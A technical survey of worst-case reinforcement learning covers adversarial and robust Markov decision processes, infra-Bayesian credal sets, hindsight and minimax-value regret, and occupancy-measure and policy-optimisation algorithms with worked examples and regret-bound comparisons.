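# Worst-case reinforcement learning: adversarial and robust Markov decision processes, and infra-Bayesian credal sets

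## Decision processes, losses and two ways to measure regret

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a learner can come to make good decisions by acting, observing the results and adjusting. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which dates from the late 1940s and 1950s, when researchers used it for operations problems such as managing an inventory. An MDP consists of states, actions, a loss for each action in each state, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. Much of the theory depends on the losses and probabilities staying the same, because a learner can then estimate them from repeated experience and the estimates will remain valid.

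Three bodies of theory drop this assumption. In an adversarial MDP, the losses, and in some versions the transition probabilities, may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities lie somewhere in a set, and the goal is a guarantee that holds for every member of it. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda on AI alignment, uses sets of whole environments as its hypotheses. All three treat whatever the model leaves open as the choice of an opponent, "nature", who tries to make the learner's loss large. Nature is a device for computing guarantees and doesn't imply that the world is hostile. If a policy guarantees a bound on its loss under nature's worst permitted choice, the same bound holds under every other permitted choice.

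### The finite-horizon MDP

The learner acts in episodes of $H$ steps. At step $h$ it is in a state $s$, picks an action $a$, incurs a loss $\ell_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and moves to a state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$, where $P$ is called the kernel. A history is the list of states and actions so far, and a policy $\pi$ gives a probability distribution over actions for each history. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. The policy and kernel together determine how often the learner visits each state and action (the policy's occupancy measure), and therefore its expected loss.

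Take a machine that is either working ($W$) or faulty ($F$). Running it costs nothing in $W$ and 0.6 in $F$. Repairing it costs 0.8 in either state and leaves it working. A working machine that runs turns faulty with probability 0.5; a faulty machine that runs stays faulty. Let $V_h(s)$, the value function, be the smallest expected loss from state $s$ at step $h$ to the end of the episode. With $V_{H+1}=0$, the Bellman recursion computes it backwards:

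$$V_h(s)=\min_a\Big[\ell_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

For $H=3$, a repair at the last step cannot reduce any later loss, so running is best in both states, and $V_3(W)=0$ and $V_3(F)=0.6$. One step earlier, running a working machine gives an expected loss of $0.5\cdot 0+0.5\cdot 0.6=0.3$. For a faulty machine, running gives $0.6+0.6=1.2$ and repairing gives 0.8, so $V_2(W)=0.3$ and $V_2(F)=0.8$. The same arithmetic at the first step gives $V_1(W)=0.55$ and $V_1(F)=1.1$. The best policy repairs a faulty machine at steps 1 and 2 and runs it at step 3. This policy depends on the step but not on earlier states or actions, because the kernel depends only on the current state and action. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) point out in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* that when transitions change between episodes, the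 best policy may need the whole history of the episode.

The discounted version has no last step. It multiplies the loss at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma<1$, and the recursion becomes an equation with $V$ on both sides:

$$V(s)=\min_a\Big[\ell(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The right-hand side, read as an operation on $V$, is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two candidate value functions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its size. Applying it repeatedly therefore converges to a unique solution from any starting guess. Grand-Clément (2026) proves this in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, along with its main consequence, that a single stationary and deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. For the machine with $\gamma=0.9$, that policy is to run when working and repair when faulty, with $V(W)\approx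 2.48$ and $V(F)\approx 3.03$.

### Environments

An environment is a rule that gives a distribution over the next observation for every history and action. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of a bird choosing among levers. A lever yields seeds for certain if it was not the last one the bird stepped on, and with probability 0.5 otherwise. An MDP is the special case in which the observation is the next state and its distribution depends only on the latest state and action.

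The lever environment becomes an MDP if the state records which lever was pulled last. The Markov assumption matters more for learning about an environment than for describing it, because any environment can be described as an MDP by using the entire history as the state. But then no state recurs within a run, so a learner that relies on repeated visits has none to learn from.

### Credal sets and worst-case expectation

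Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and nothing more is known about that probability. The set of all distributions with heads-probability in $[0.4,0.6]$ is a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. The worst-case expectation of a loss is its highest expected value over the distributions in the set. If a learner loses 1 on heads and 0 on tails, the worst-case expectation is 0.6, attained when heads has probability 0.6. If it loses 1 on tails and 0 on heads instead, the worst-case expectation is also 0.6, attained when heads has probability 0.4. The two losses always sum to 1, so their expectations under any single distribution also sum to 1, but their worst-case expectations sum to 1.2.

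Expected loss is linear in the distribution, so only the extreme points 0.4 and 0.6 matter here. For the same reason, adding mixtures of a set's members to the set never changes its worst-case expectation, so we can assume the set is convex without loss of generality.

The learner can lower its worst-case expected loss from 0.6 to 0.5 by privately tossing a fair coin to decide which side to bet on. Its expected loss at heads-probability $p$ is then $\tfrac12 p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12$, whatever $p$ is. This works only if $p$ does not depend on the outcome of the private toss. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains the worst-case rule as though an adversary were selecting a distribution from the set. Infra-Bayesian theory applies this rule to complete histories. Its hypotheses, called causal laws, assign each policy a credal set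 over histories. The theory also has objects more general than credal sets, which the introductory sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* leaves to its last part.

### What nature controls, when it moves and what it remembers

Nature may control the losses, the transitions or both. The timing of its moves matters as much as their range, as an example adapted from Grand-Clément shows. A learner comes to the same fork $n$ times. One action leads to a good state with loss 0, the other to a bad state with loss 1, and both states lead back to the fork. Two transition kernels are possible, and they differ in which action leads to the good state.

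- Nature picks a kernel before play and keeps it. The learner tosses a coin at the first fork, sees where it ends up, and knows the good action from then on. Its expected total loss is $\tfrac12$, however large $n$ is.
- Nature picks afresh at each fork, before seeing the action. The learner can do no better than toss a coin every time, for a total of $n/2$.
- Nature picks afresh after seeing the action. It sends the learner to the bad state every time, and the total is $n$.

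In episodic problems, nature often commits once per episode. In *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) let the opponent see the learner's policy for the coming episode and everything that happened in earlier ones, but not the learner's future random draws. Randomizing can therefore still protect the learner, which it could not do if the opponent saw the learner's action before responding. An opponent that reacts to the past is called adaptive, while an oblivious opponent fixes its whole sequence of choices in advance.

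Settings also differ in what the learner observes. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) defines full-information feedback as showing the learner the loss of every state and action after the episode ends. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the losses on the path it took. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) studies a more restrictive form, aggregate bandit feedback, in which the learner sees only the episode's total loss. When transitions also change, feedback about them can be full or bandit independently of feedback about losses. Schlisselberg and colleagues also treat the mixed cases, in which the learner observes the whole transition kernel but only the losses on its path, or all the losses but only the transitions on its path.

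### Two regrets

Total loss alone says little about a learner, since a low total may only mean that nature was mild. Regret compares the total with a benchmark. Write $V_t^{\pi}$ for the expected loss of policy $\pi$ in episode $t$, given what nature chose there, and $\pi_t$ for the policy that the learner used. Over $T$ episodes, hindsight regret (also "external regret") is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}V_t^{\pi_t}-\min_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}V_t^{\pi}.$$

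The benchmark is the best single policy chosen after the fact. The alternative benchmark is the minimax value $v^*$, the smallest expected loss per episode that some policy guarantees whatever nature does within its limits. Minimax-value regret (in the literature on games, "Nash-value regret") is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}V_t^{\pi_t}-T\,v^*.$$

A guessing game shows the difference. Each episode has one step and two actions, $a$ and $b$. Nature assigns loss 0 to one action and loss 1 to the other. Choosing by a fair coin flip guarantees an expected loss of $\tfrac12$, and no policy guarantees less, so $v^*=\tfrac12$. Suppose the zero-loss actions over six episodes are $a,a,b,a,a,b$. Always playing $a$ would give a total loss of 2, always playing $b$ would give 4, and six times the minimax value is 3.

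| Learner | Total loss | Hindsight regret | Minimax-value regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays $a$ | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 3 (expected) | 1 | 0 |
| Starts with $b$, then copies the last free action | 4 | 2 | 1 |

If the opponent keeps favouring $a$ two times in three, the coin-tosser still meets its guarantee, with minimax-value regret of zero, but its hindsight regret grows as $T/6$ because it does not exploit the pattern.

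Minimax-value regret is never larger than hindsight regret, because the best policy in hindsight does at least as well as the minimax policy on the actual sequence, and the minimax policy loses at most $Tv^*$. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives this inequality in terms of rewards. It switches to minimax-value regret, the weaker measure, because low hindsight regret can be impossible for any algorithm to achieve when nature controls the transitions and its moves are hidden.

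The minimax benchmark, unlike the hindsight benchmark, also depends on what nature is allowed to do. Suppose nature must give $a$ a loss of 0 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. Then always playing $a$ guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.4 per episode, the benchmark for six episodes drops from 3 to 2.4, and the coin-tosser has a regret of 0.6 on the same sequence. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses a benchmark of this kind. Each option has a fixed but unknown credal set over outcomes, and regret is measured against the value of the game in which an adversary picks from that set.

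When nature is adaptive, hindsight regret evaluates an alternative policy against the choices nature actually made, although nature might have responded differently to that policy. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) instead uses policy regret, where the benchmark is the loss the alternative would have incurred had the learner played it from the start.

### Why sublinear regret counts as learning

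Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $T$, so that regret divided by $T$ goes to zero. The learner's average loss then comes arbitrarily close to the benchmark or falls below it. The growth rate of regret determines how long this takes. With regret $\sqrt T$, the average excess is $1/\sqrt T$, which reaches 0.01 after 10,000 episodes. With regret $T^{2/3}$, reaching 0.01 takes a million episodes. If regret is linear, the learner keeps repeating some mistake at a constant rate.

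Minimax-value regret is a test of learning only when the learner starts out ignorant of the game, as in Tian and colleagues' setting, where it does not know the transition function. The coin-tosser above has zero regret but learns nothing, because it could work out the minimax policy beforehand.

Episodes also matter here because each one starts afresh, so no mistake is permanent. Without resets, there can be traps. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses an example from Marcus Hutter in which going left at the first step leads to heaven (loss 0 forever) and going right leads to hell (loss 1 forever), and adds a second environment with the directions swapped. A learner that does not know which environment it is in, and goes left with probability $q$, has an average loss of $1-q$ in the first and $q$ in the second. At least one of these is $\tfrac12$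 or more, and nothing the learner does later can reduce it.

The same two environments show how worst-case criteria differ from the Bayesian one. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over environments, called a prior, and minimises its expected loss under that prior. If the prior gives probability 0.4 to left being heaven and 0.6 to right, the Bayes-optimal policy goes right. Its expected loss is 0.4, and so is its Bayesian regret, since a learner that knew the environment would lose nothing. But if left is heaven, the Bayesian learner loses 1 forever, because its first observation reveals the environment only after it has made an irreversible choice. A learner that minimises its worst-case expected loss tosses a fair coin, which gives an expected loss of 0.5 in both environments. This is 0.1 more than the Bayesian learner's expected loss under the prior, but the guarantee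 holds without the prior. Which policy is preferable depends on how far one trusts the prior.

### Notation and conversions

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $H$, $T$ | steps per episode, number of episodes |
| $S$, $A$ | number of states over all steps, number of actions |
| $\ell$, $P$ | loss function with values in $[0,1]$, kernel |
| $\pi$, $V$ | policy, value function (expected remaining loss) |
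| $v^*$ | minimax value of one episode |
| $\gamma$ | discount factor |

$S$ counts the same situation at two different steps as two states, so the three-step machine has $S=6$. Liu and colleagues count this way. Schlisselberg and colleagues count the states available at each step, and Tian and colleagues use the largest number of states at any one step, so their $S$ can be smaller by a factor of up to $H$. All three groups write $K$ for the number of episodes.

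Results stated for rewards $r\in[0,1]$ convert to losses through $\ell=1-r$. Maximising the worst-case reward becomes minimising the worst-case loss, the maximin value becomes the minimax value, and regret stays the same. In an ordinary MDP, one can replace rewards that depend on the next state by their average over next states. In a robust MDP, that average depends on the kernel, which nature chooses, and Grand-Clément warns that the replacement is not valid in general.

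## Losses chosen by an adversary

In the basic adversarial MDP, nature picks a loss function $\ell_t$ for each episode $t$, while the transitions follow the same kernel $P$ throughout. The problem gets much harder if the kernel can change too. The machine from the first section would be an example if it always wore out at the same rate but the price of a repair changed from day to day. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour introduced the model in *Online Markov Decision Processes* (2009), and Yu, Mannor and Shimkin studied it in the same year in *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes*.

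The goal is low hindsight regret. Keeping a running score for every deterministic policy and favouring those with low past losses is impractical, because even 100 states with 4 actions each allow $4^{100}$ policies, or about $10^{60}$. Even-Dar and colleagues avoided this enumeration by running a separate learner over the actions in each state. Rosenberg and Mansour (2019) report in *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* that this gave regret of order $\tau^2\sqrt{T\ln A}$ for a learner that knows the kernel and sees every loss. Here $\tau$ bounds the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop mattering. Yu and colleagues obtained regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The results of Even-Dar and Yu are both for a single process that never resets. In the episodic setting, most progress until recently came from describing policies differently.

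### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ gives, for each state and action, the probability $q^\pi(s,a)$ that the learner visits $s$ and takes $a$ during an episode. Since $S$ counts the same situation at two steps as two states, the learner visits each state at most once per episode, and its expected loss is a weighted sum:

$$V_t^{\pi}=\sum_{s,a}q^{\pi}(s,a)\,\ell_t(s,a)=\langle q^{\pi},\ell_t\rangle.$$

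Suppose the three-step machine starts in working order, and the policy repairs it only if it is faulty at step 2 and otherwise runs it. The machine is faulty at step 2 with probability 0.5, so the measure puts 0.5 on repairing at that step. At step 3 it is faulty with probability 0.25. The expected loss is $0.5\cdot 0.8+0.25\cdot 0.6=0.55$, the same value as the Bellman recursion gave. If nature raises the loss for a repair to 1 in the next episode, the measure stays the same and the expected loss becomes 0.65.

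Expected loss is not linear in the action probabilities themselves, because the chance of reaching a late state depends on the product of the action probabilities along the way. Suppose a learner chooses left or right, moves to a state that records its choice, and then chooses left or right again. Its loss is 1 if the two choices differ and 0 otherwise, so "always left" and "always right" both have a loss of 0. Averaging the action probabilities of these two policies gives a policy that tosses a fair coin in every state, which has an expected loss of 0.5. If we average their occupancy measures instead, we get a policy that tosses a fair coin for the first choice and then repeats that choice, so its loss is 0.

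For a given kernel, the valid occupancy measures are exactly the non-negative $q$ that put total mass 1 on the initial state and conserve flow everywhere else:

$$\sum_{a}q(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\qquad\text{for every later state }s'.$$

So the probability of entering a state equals the probability of acting in it. These conditions are linear, and the measures that satisfy them form a polytope $\Delta(P)$. The learner can recover a policy from any point $q$ in this polytope by normalising, $\pi(a\mid s)=q(s,a)/\sum_b q(s,b)$. Markov policies are enough when the kernel is fixed, because the occupancy measure of a history-dependent policy also lies in $\Delta(P)$, and the Markov policy recovered from that measure has the same expected loss under every loss function.

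The hindsight regret is now

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle q_t-q^*,\ell_t\rangle,$$

where $q_t$ is the learner's measure in episode $t$ and $q^*$ is the best fixed one. This is online linear optimisation, a standard problem in which a learner repeatedly picks a point of a convex set and then pays a linear loss that an opponent chose. Nothing about states or transitions remains except the shape of the set.

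### Mirror descent when the learner knows the kernel

A good algorithm has to change its measure gradually. Always playing the measure that would have done best so far fails even in the guessing game of the first section, because nature can put the loss of 1 on whichever action is ahead. The learner then loses in every episode, while the better of the two fixed actions loses at most half the time.

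O-REPS (online relative entropy policy search), which Zimin and Neu published in 2013, does this by mirror descent. After each episode it solves

$$q_{t+1}=\arg\min_{q\in\Delta(P)}\Big\{\eta\,\langle q,\hat\ell_t\rangle+D(q\,\|\,q_t)\Big\},$$

where $\hat\ell_t$ is the loss function or an estimate of it, $\eta$ is a learning rate, and $D$ is the relative entropy, which penalises moving far from $q_t$. The computation splits into two steps. The algorithm multiplies each $q_t(s,a)$ by $e^{-\eta\hat\ell_t(s,a)}$, which shrinks the entries with high losses but generally breaks flow conservation. It then projects the result back onto the polytope by finding the point of $\Delta(P)$ with the smallest relative entropy to it. The projection is a convex problem with linear constraints, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time.

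A short calculation gives the rate. Zhang (2026), in *B²OMD*, states the standard bound for non-negative loss estimates: the regret on the estimated losses is at most

$$\frac{H\ln(SA)}{\eta}+\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s,a}q_t(s,a)\,\hat\ell_t(s,a)^2.$$

The left term comes from starting far from the best measure, and the right term comes from updating after each episode. With full information, $\hat\ell_t=\ell_t\le 1$, and the entries of $q_t$ sum to $H$, so the right term is at most $\eta HT$. Choosing $\eta$ to balance the two terms gives a regret of order $H\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms.

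With bandit feedback the learner has no loss for the pairs it did not visit. O-REPS fills the gaps with an importance-weighted estimate:

$$\hat\ell_t(s,a)=\frac{\ell_t(s,a)}{q_t(s,a)}\ \text{ if the learner visited }(s,a),\qquad \hat\ell_t(s,a)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

If the learner reaches a pair in 1% of episodes and the loss there is 0.5, the estimate is 50 in those episodes and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.5 but has a high variance. The expected value of $q_t(s,a)\,\hat\ell_t(s,a)^2$ is $\ell_t(s,a)^2$, which can be 1 for every pair, however rarely the learner visits it. The inner sum can therefore reach $SA$ instead of $H$, and balancing now gives a regret of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$. Zimin and Neu also proved a lower bound of the same order.

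For $H=10$, $S=100$, $A=4$ and $T=1{,}000{,}000$, no learner can lose more than $HT=10{,}000{,}000$ in total, so a larger bound gives no information. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rate is 10,000 with full information and about 63,000, or 0.063 per episode, with bandit feedback.

The same method handles some nonlinear objectives. Rosenberg and Mansour allow any criterion that is a convex function of the occupancy measure. In one of their examples, the criterion is the largest of the learner's total losses under several loss functions. Mirror descent then uses a subgradient of the criterion, a linear approximation from below, in place of the loss.

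### When the learner must also learn the kernel

O-REPS uses the kernel twice, once to define the polytope and once to compute the visiting probability $q_t(s,a)$ in the loss estimate. Rosenberg and Mansour removed the need to know the kernel when defining the polytope. Their algorithm keeps a confidence set of kernels consistent with the transitions observed so far, and runs mirror descent over the occupancy measures of all of them. With full information, its regret is $HS\sqrt{AT}$. In a second 2019 paper, they turned to bandit feedback and divided the observed loss by a visiting probability computed from the algorithm's current model. This probability can be too high or too low, and they could prove only a $T^{3/4}$ regret rate.

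Jin and colleagues lowered the bandit rate to $HS\sqrt{AT}$ with UOB-REPS (upper occupancy bound relative entropy policy search).

1. For each state, action and next state, the algorithm records the observed frequency $\bar P(s'\mid s,a)$ over $N(s,a)$ visits. Its confidence set $\mathcal P$ contains every kernel that differs from $\bar P(s'\mid s,a)$ by at most about $2\sqrt{\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,\iota/N(s,a)}+5\iota/N(s,a)$, where $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor. The true kernel lies in all the sets with high probability. The algorithm recomputes the set only when the visit count of some pair has doubled.
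2. Mirror descent picks a measure $\hat q_t$ from those that are valid for some kernel in $\mathcal P$, and the learner plays the corresponding policy $\pi_t$.
3. For every visited pair, the algorithm computes the upper occupancy bound $u_t(s,a)$, the highest probability of visiting $(s,a)$ that any kernel in $\mathcal P$ gives to $\pi_t$. It uses $\ell_t(s,a)/(u_t(s,a)+\gamma)$ as the loss estimate, with a small constant $\gamma$ for stability.

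Since $u_t$ is at least the true visiting probability, the estimate is too low on average. The underestimate is largest for states whose visiting probability is most uncertain, which steers the learner towards poorly explored states.

A backward recursion can compute the maximum in the third step one state and action at a time, because the set constrains each state and action separately (in robust MDP terms, it is (s,a)-rectangular). Suppose an action leads to three states with observed frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each uncertain by 0.1, and the chances of reaching the target from those states are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The maximising kernel shifts 0.1 of probability from the first state to the third, which raises the overall chance of reaching the target from 0.35 to 0.43.

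To bound the regret, Jin and colleagues write it as a sum of four terms:

$$\underbrace{\sum_t\langle q_t-\hat q_t,\ell_t\rangle}_{\text{occupancy error}}+\underbrace{\sum_t\langle\hat q_t,\ell_t-\hat\ell_t\rangle}_{\text{learner's bias}}+\underbrace{\sum_t\langle\hat q_t-q^*,\hat\ell_t\rangle}_{\text{mirror descent}}+\underbrace{\sum_t\langle q^*,\hat\ell_t-\ell_t\rangle}_{\text{benchmark's bias}}.$$

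The mirror-descent term is of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$, as with a known kernel. If $\gamma=0$, the benchmark's bias is at most zero on average because the estimates are too low. The occupancy error and the learner's bias raise the bound to $HS\sqrt{AT}$. Both measure how far the true visiting probabilities can be from those of another kernel in the set.

After $N$ visits to a state-action pair, the total error in its next-state probabilities is about $\sqrt{n/N}$, where $n$ is the number of possible next states. This error can affect up to $H$ steps of loss. In the running example there are 10 states at each step. Summing over visits gives $\sqrt{10\cdot 10\cdot AT}=20{,}000$ per step, and multiplying by 10 steps and by $H=10$ gives 2,000,000. The bound also depends on the shape of the confidence set. With the older sets, which limit only the total error over all next states, Jin and colleagues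 could prove no better than $HS^2\sqrt{AT}$, which is 200 million here, or twenty times the trivial bound.

The lower bound for an unknown kernel is $H\sqrt{SAT}$, or 200,000 in the example. It comes from a 2018 paper by Jin, Allen-Zhu, Bubeck and Jordan and a 2021 paper by Domingues and colleagues. Zhang points out that the hard cases used to prove it share one fixed loss function and differ only in their transitions, so seeing every loss would not help. The lower bound was smaller than the upper bound by a factor of $\sqrt S$, or 10 in the example, and Jin and colleagues posed closing this gap as an open problem.

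The gap may not be inherent, because it can be avoided when losses are fixed. To evaluate a policy, a learner needs only one number per state and action, the average of the value function over next states, rather than every next-state probability. For a value function chosen in advance, the error in that average is about $H/\sqrt N$ regardless of the number of next states. Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour (2026), in *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, explain why the usual form of this argument fails when losses are adversarial. Proofs for fixed losses focus on the optimal value function and show that the learner's policy in each episode is closely tied to the optimal policy. With adversarial losses, the analysis compares the learner's policies with the optimal policy only in total over all episodes. The relevant value function also keeps changing,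 and it depends on the same data that the learner used to estimate the kernel.

### Policy optimisation

The routes around this obstacle began with a different family of algorithms. Policy optimisation never touches the polytope. Each state keeps its own distribution over actions, as in Even-Dar and colleagues' original algorithm, and typically updates it by a formula such as

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{-\eta\,\hat Q_t(s,a)}.$$

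Here $\hat Q_t(s,a)$ estimates the expected loss from $s$ to the end of the episode if the learner takes $a$ and then follows $\pi_t$. These updates are local and require little computation, whereas O-REPS and UOB-REPS must solve an optimisation problem over all states jointly after every episode. Widely used deep reinforcement learning methods such as TRPO and PPO also use local updates, which is partly why theorists want guarantees for this family.

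An identity called the performance difference lemma explains why local updates can work:

$$\sum_t\big(V_t^{\pi_t}-V_t^{\pi^*}\big)=\sum_s q^*(s)\sum_t\sum_a\big(\pi_t(a\mid s)-\pi^*(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_t(s,a).$$

The regret is a sum of regrets, one for each state, weighted by how often the best policy $\pi^*$ visits that state. This is a problem when $\pi^*$ often visits a state that the learner rarely sees, because errors there add a lot to the regret and the learner has little data to correct them. Luo, Wei and Lee (2021) addressed this by subtracting an exploration bonus from $\hat Q_t$, which makes rarely visited parts of the MDP appear to have lower loss. They obtained regret bounds of $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ for a known kernel and $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ for an unknown one, both a factor of $H$ worse than the bounds for the occupancy-measure algorithms.

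That factor turned out to come from the analysis and the form of the bonus. In October 2026 Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*, traced it to double counting. Each $\hat Q_t(s,a)$ sums the losses over all remaining steps, so bounding the fluctuations state by state counts the same late loss again at every earlier step. They replaced the ordinary value function with a "regularised" one, which averages over actions in a way that leans towards the cheaper ones:

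$$\tilde V(s)=-\frac1\eta\,\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-\eta\,\tilde Q(s,a)}.$$

This value is never higher than the ordinary average, so it acts as a built-in exploration bonus. It also links the states, because the local updates together solve a single optimisation problem over occupancy measures. The regret bound for an unknown kernel is $HS\sqrt{AT}$, which matches the UOB-REPS rate, including the extra $\sqrt S$.

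Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, removed the $\sqrt S$ a month later. They estimate the visiting probability of $\pi_t$ from future episodes, and keep changing the policy in the meantime. Past episodes are awkward to use because $\pi_t$ depends on them. Playing $\pi_t$ again for many episodes avoids that dependence but slows down learning.

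This works because a trajectory from a later policy can stand in for one from $\pi_t$. A trajectory's probability is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio of its probabilities under two policies. The algorithm can therefore keep each later trajectory with a probability based on this ratio, so that the kept trajectories are distributed as if $\pi_t had produced them. It then counts kept trajectories until one visits $(s,a)$. This count is an estimate of $1/q_t(s,a)$, the factor that the loss estimate needs. If $\pi_t$ visits the pair with probability 0.01, for example, the count is 100 on average. During the count, the algorithm treats the feedback from episode $t$ as delayed, a situation that earlier theory covered. It stops counting for pairs that would take too long and compensates for the resulting error with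 a large exploration bonus. The regret is $H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAT}$, the first bound for this setting with the right dependence on $S$.

At the end of November, Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Regret in Adversarial MDPs via Model-Free Self-Normalized Policy Optimization*, found a simpler method with a better rate, $H^{7/4}\sqrt{SAT}$. Their algorithm keeps no estimate of the kernel. It freezes each state's action distribution for a block of episodes, with longer blocks for states the learner reaches less often. At the end of a block, it divides the losses accumulated for that state by the number of visits. For a state visited 12 times in 1,024 episodes, this in effect uses $12/1024$ as the visiting probability. The policies at other states may change during the block, but only slowly, and the proof shows that the resulting bias is a small fraction of the quantity being estimated.

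### Reaching the lower bound

Two papers from November 2026 attain a regret of $H\sqrt{SAT}$, and both return to occupancy measures. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) proves that the bound holds with high probability, and Zhang independently proves it for the expected regret. Each proof has to replace the two largest terms in the UOB-REPS analysis with terms smaller than the width of a confidence set.

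Li and Tsuchiya deal with the occupancy error by making it part of the learning problem. Suppose the estimated kernel predicts an average remaining loss of 3 after some action, and the learner arrives in a state where the predicted remaining loss is 3.4. The difference of 0.4 is a temporal-difference error, a quantity familiar from other parts of reinforcement learning. In expectation, the sum of these errors over an episode equals the amount by which the estimated kernel misjudges the loss of the policy:

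$$\big\langle q^{P,\pi}-q^{\hat P,\pi},\,\ell\big\rangle=\sum_{s,a}q^{P,\pi}(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)V^{\hat P,\pi}(s').$$

The learner can compute the errors from its own trajectory, so the algorithm adds them to the loss it gives its optimiser, follow-the-regularised-leader (a close relative of mirror descent). The optimiser then handles the model's errors in the same way as changes in the losses, and the proof no longer needs to bound those errors separately. The estimates therefore needn't keep improving, and the algorithm estimates each transition probability only once, after a set number of observations.

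For the learner's bias, they refine the idea of using future episodes. When the learner observes a loss, the algorithm gives it a weight of 1. In every later episode it passes a small fraction $1/c$ of the weighted loss to the optimiser, and then reduces the weight by a factor that averages $1-q/c$, where $q$ is the visiting probability under the policy that was in use when the learner observed the loss. The total it eventually passes on is a geometric series:

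$$\frac{\ell}{c}\sum_{m=0}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac qc\Big)^m=\frac{\ell}{q}.$$

This is the importance-weighted estimate of O-REPS, applied in parts by an algorithm that never learns $q$. The algorithm uses the same ratio of action probabilities as Kulkarni and colleagues, which makes the reduction correct on average.

Zhang stays closer to UOB-REPS. The algorithm, B²OMD (bias-injected block occupancy mirror descent), keeps the confidence sets and upper occupancy bounds but plays each policy for a block of about $2S/H$ episodes, 20 in the running example. Within each block it computes an estimate $\hat V$ of the current policy's value function, and it adds an estimate of $\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\hat V(s')-\hat V(s)$ to the loss. By flow conservation, the quantity being estimated has the same total for every policy under the true kernel, so adding it doesn't change which policy is best. It does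 reduce the occupancy error to a product of two gaps, one between the true kernel and the model and one between the true value function and its estimate. Each gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, so the product shrinks like $1/N$. Summed over visits, the product therefore grows only logarithmically, whereas a single gap would grow like a square root.

B²OMD corrects the loss estimate in a similar way. Dividing by the upper bound $u$ instead of the true probability $q$ scales the estimate by $q/u$ on average, so B²OMD multiplies it by about $1+(u-\tilde q)/u$, where $\tilde q$ is the observed frequency of visits in the other half of the block. If $q/u$ is 0.9, the old estimate is 10% too low on average and the corrected one is 1% too low, because the correction squares the relative error. Both changes make the input to mirror descent noisier, which raises mirror descent's own regret from $\sqrt{HSAT}$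 to $H\sqrt{SAT}$. This increase is acceptable because no algorithm can beat $H\sqrt{SAT}$.

Since a learner with full information can ignore the extra losses, these results also settle the full-information problem. The best previous full-information rate was $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, due to Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour. Not knowing the kernel therefore increases the optimal regret by a factor of $\sqrt H$ under bandit feedback and $\sqrt{SA}$ under full information, at least when $T$ is large.

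The new algorithms in the four November papers on bandit feedback are more limited in one respect, because they assume an oblivious opponent while Jin and colleagues allow an adaptive one.

### What the bounds promise at a million episodes

The table lists the leading terms for bandit feedback, with their values for $H=10$, $S=100$, $A=4$ and $T=1{,}000{,}000$. As before, the values leave out constants and logarithms, and any value above 10,000,000 is vacuous.

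| Algorithm | Approach | Regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known kernel** | | | |
| Zimin and Neu (O-REPS) | occupancy measures | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | 63,000 |
| Luo and colleagues | policy optimisation | $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ | 632,000 |
| Li and Tsuchiya, October | policy optimisation | $\sqrt{HS(H+A)T}$ | 118,000 |
| **Unknown kernel** | | | |
| Jin and colleagues (UOB-REPS) | occupancy measures | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ | 2,000,000 |
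| Luo and colleagues | policy optimisation | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | 20,000,000 |
| Li and Tsuchiya, October | policy optimisation | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ | 2,000,000 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | policy optimisation | $H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAT}$ | 6,300,000 |
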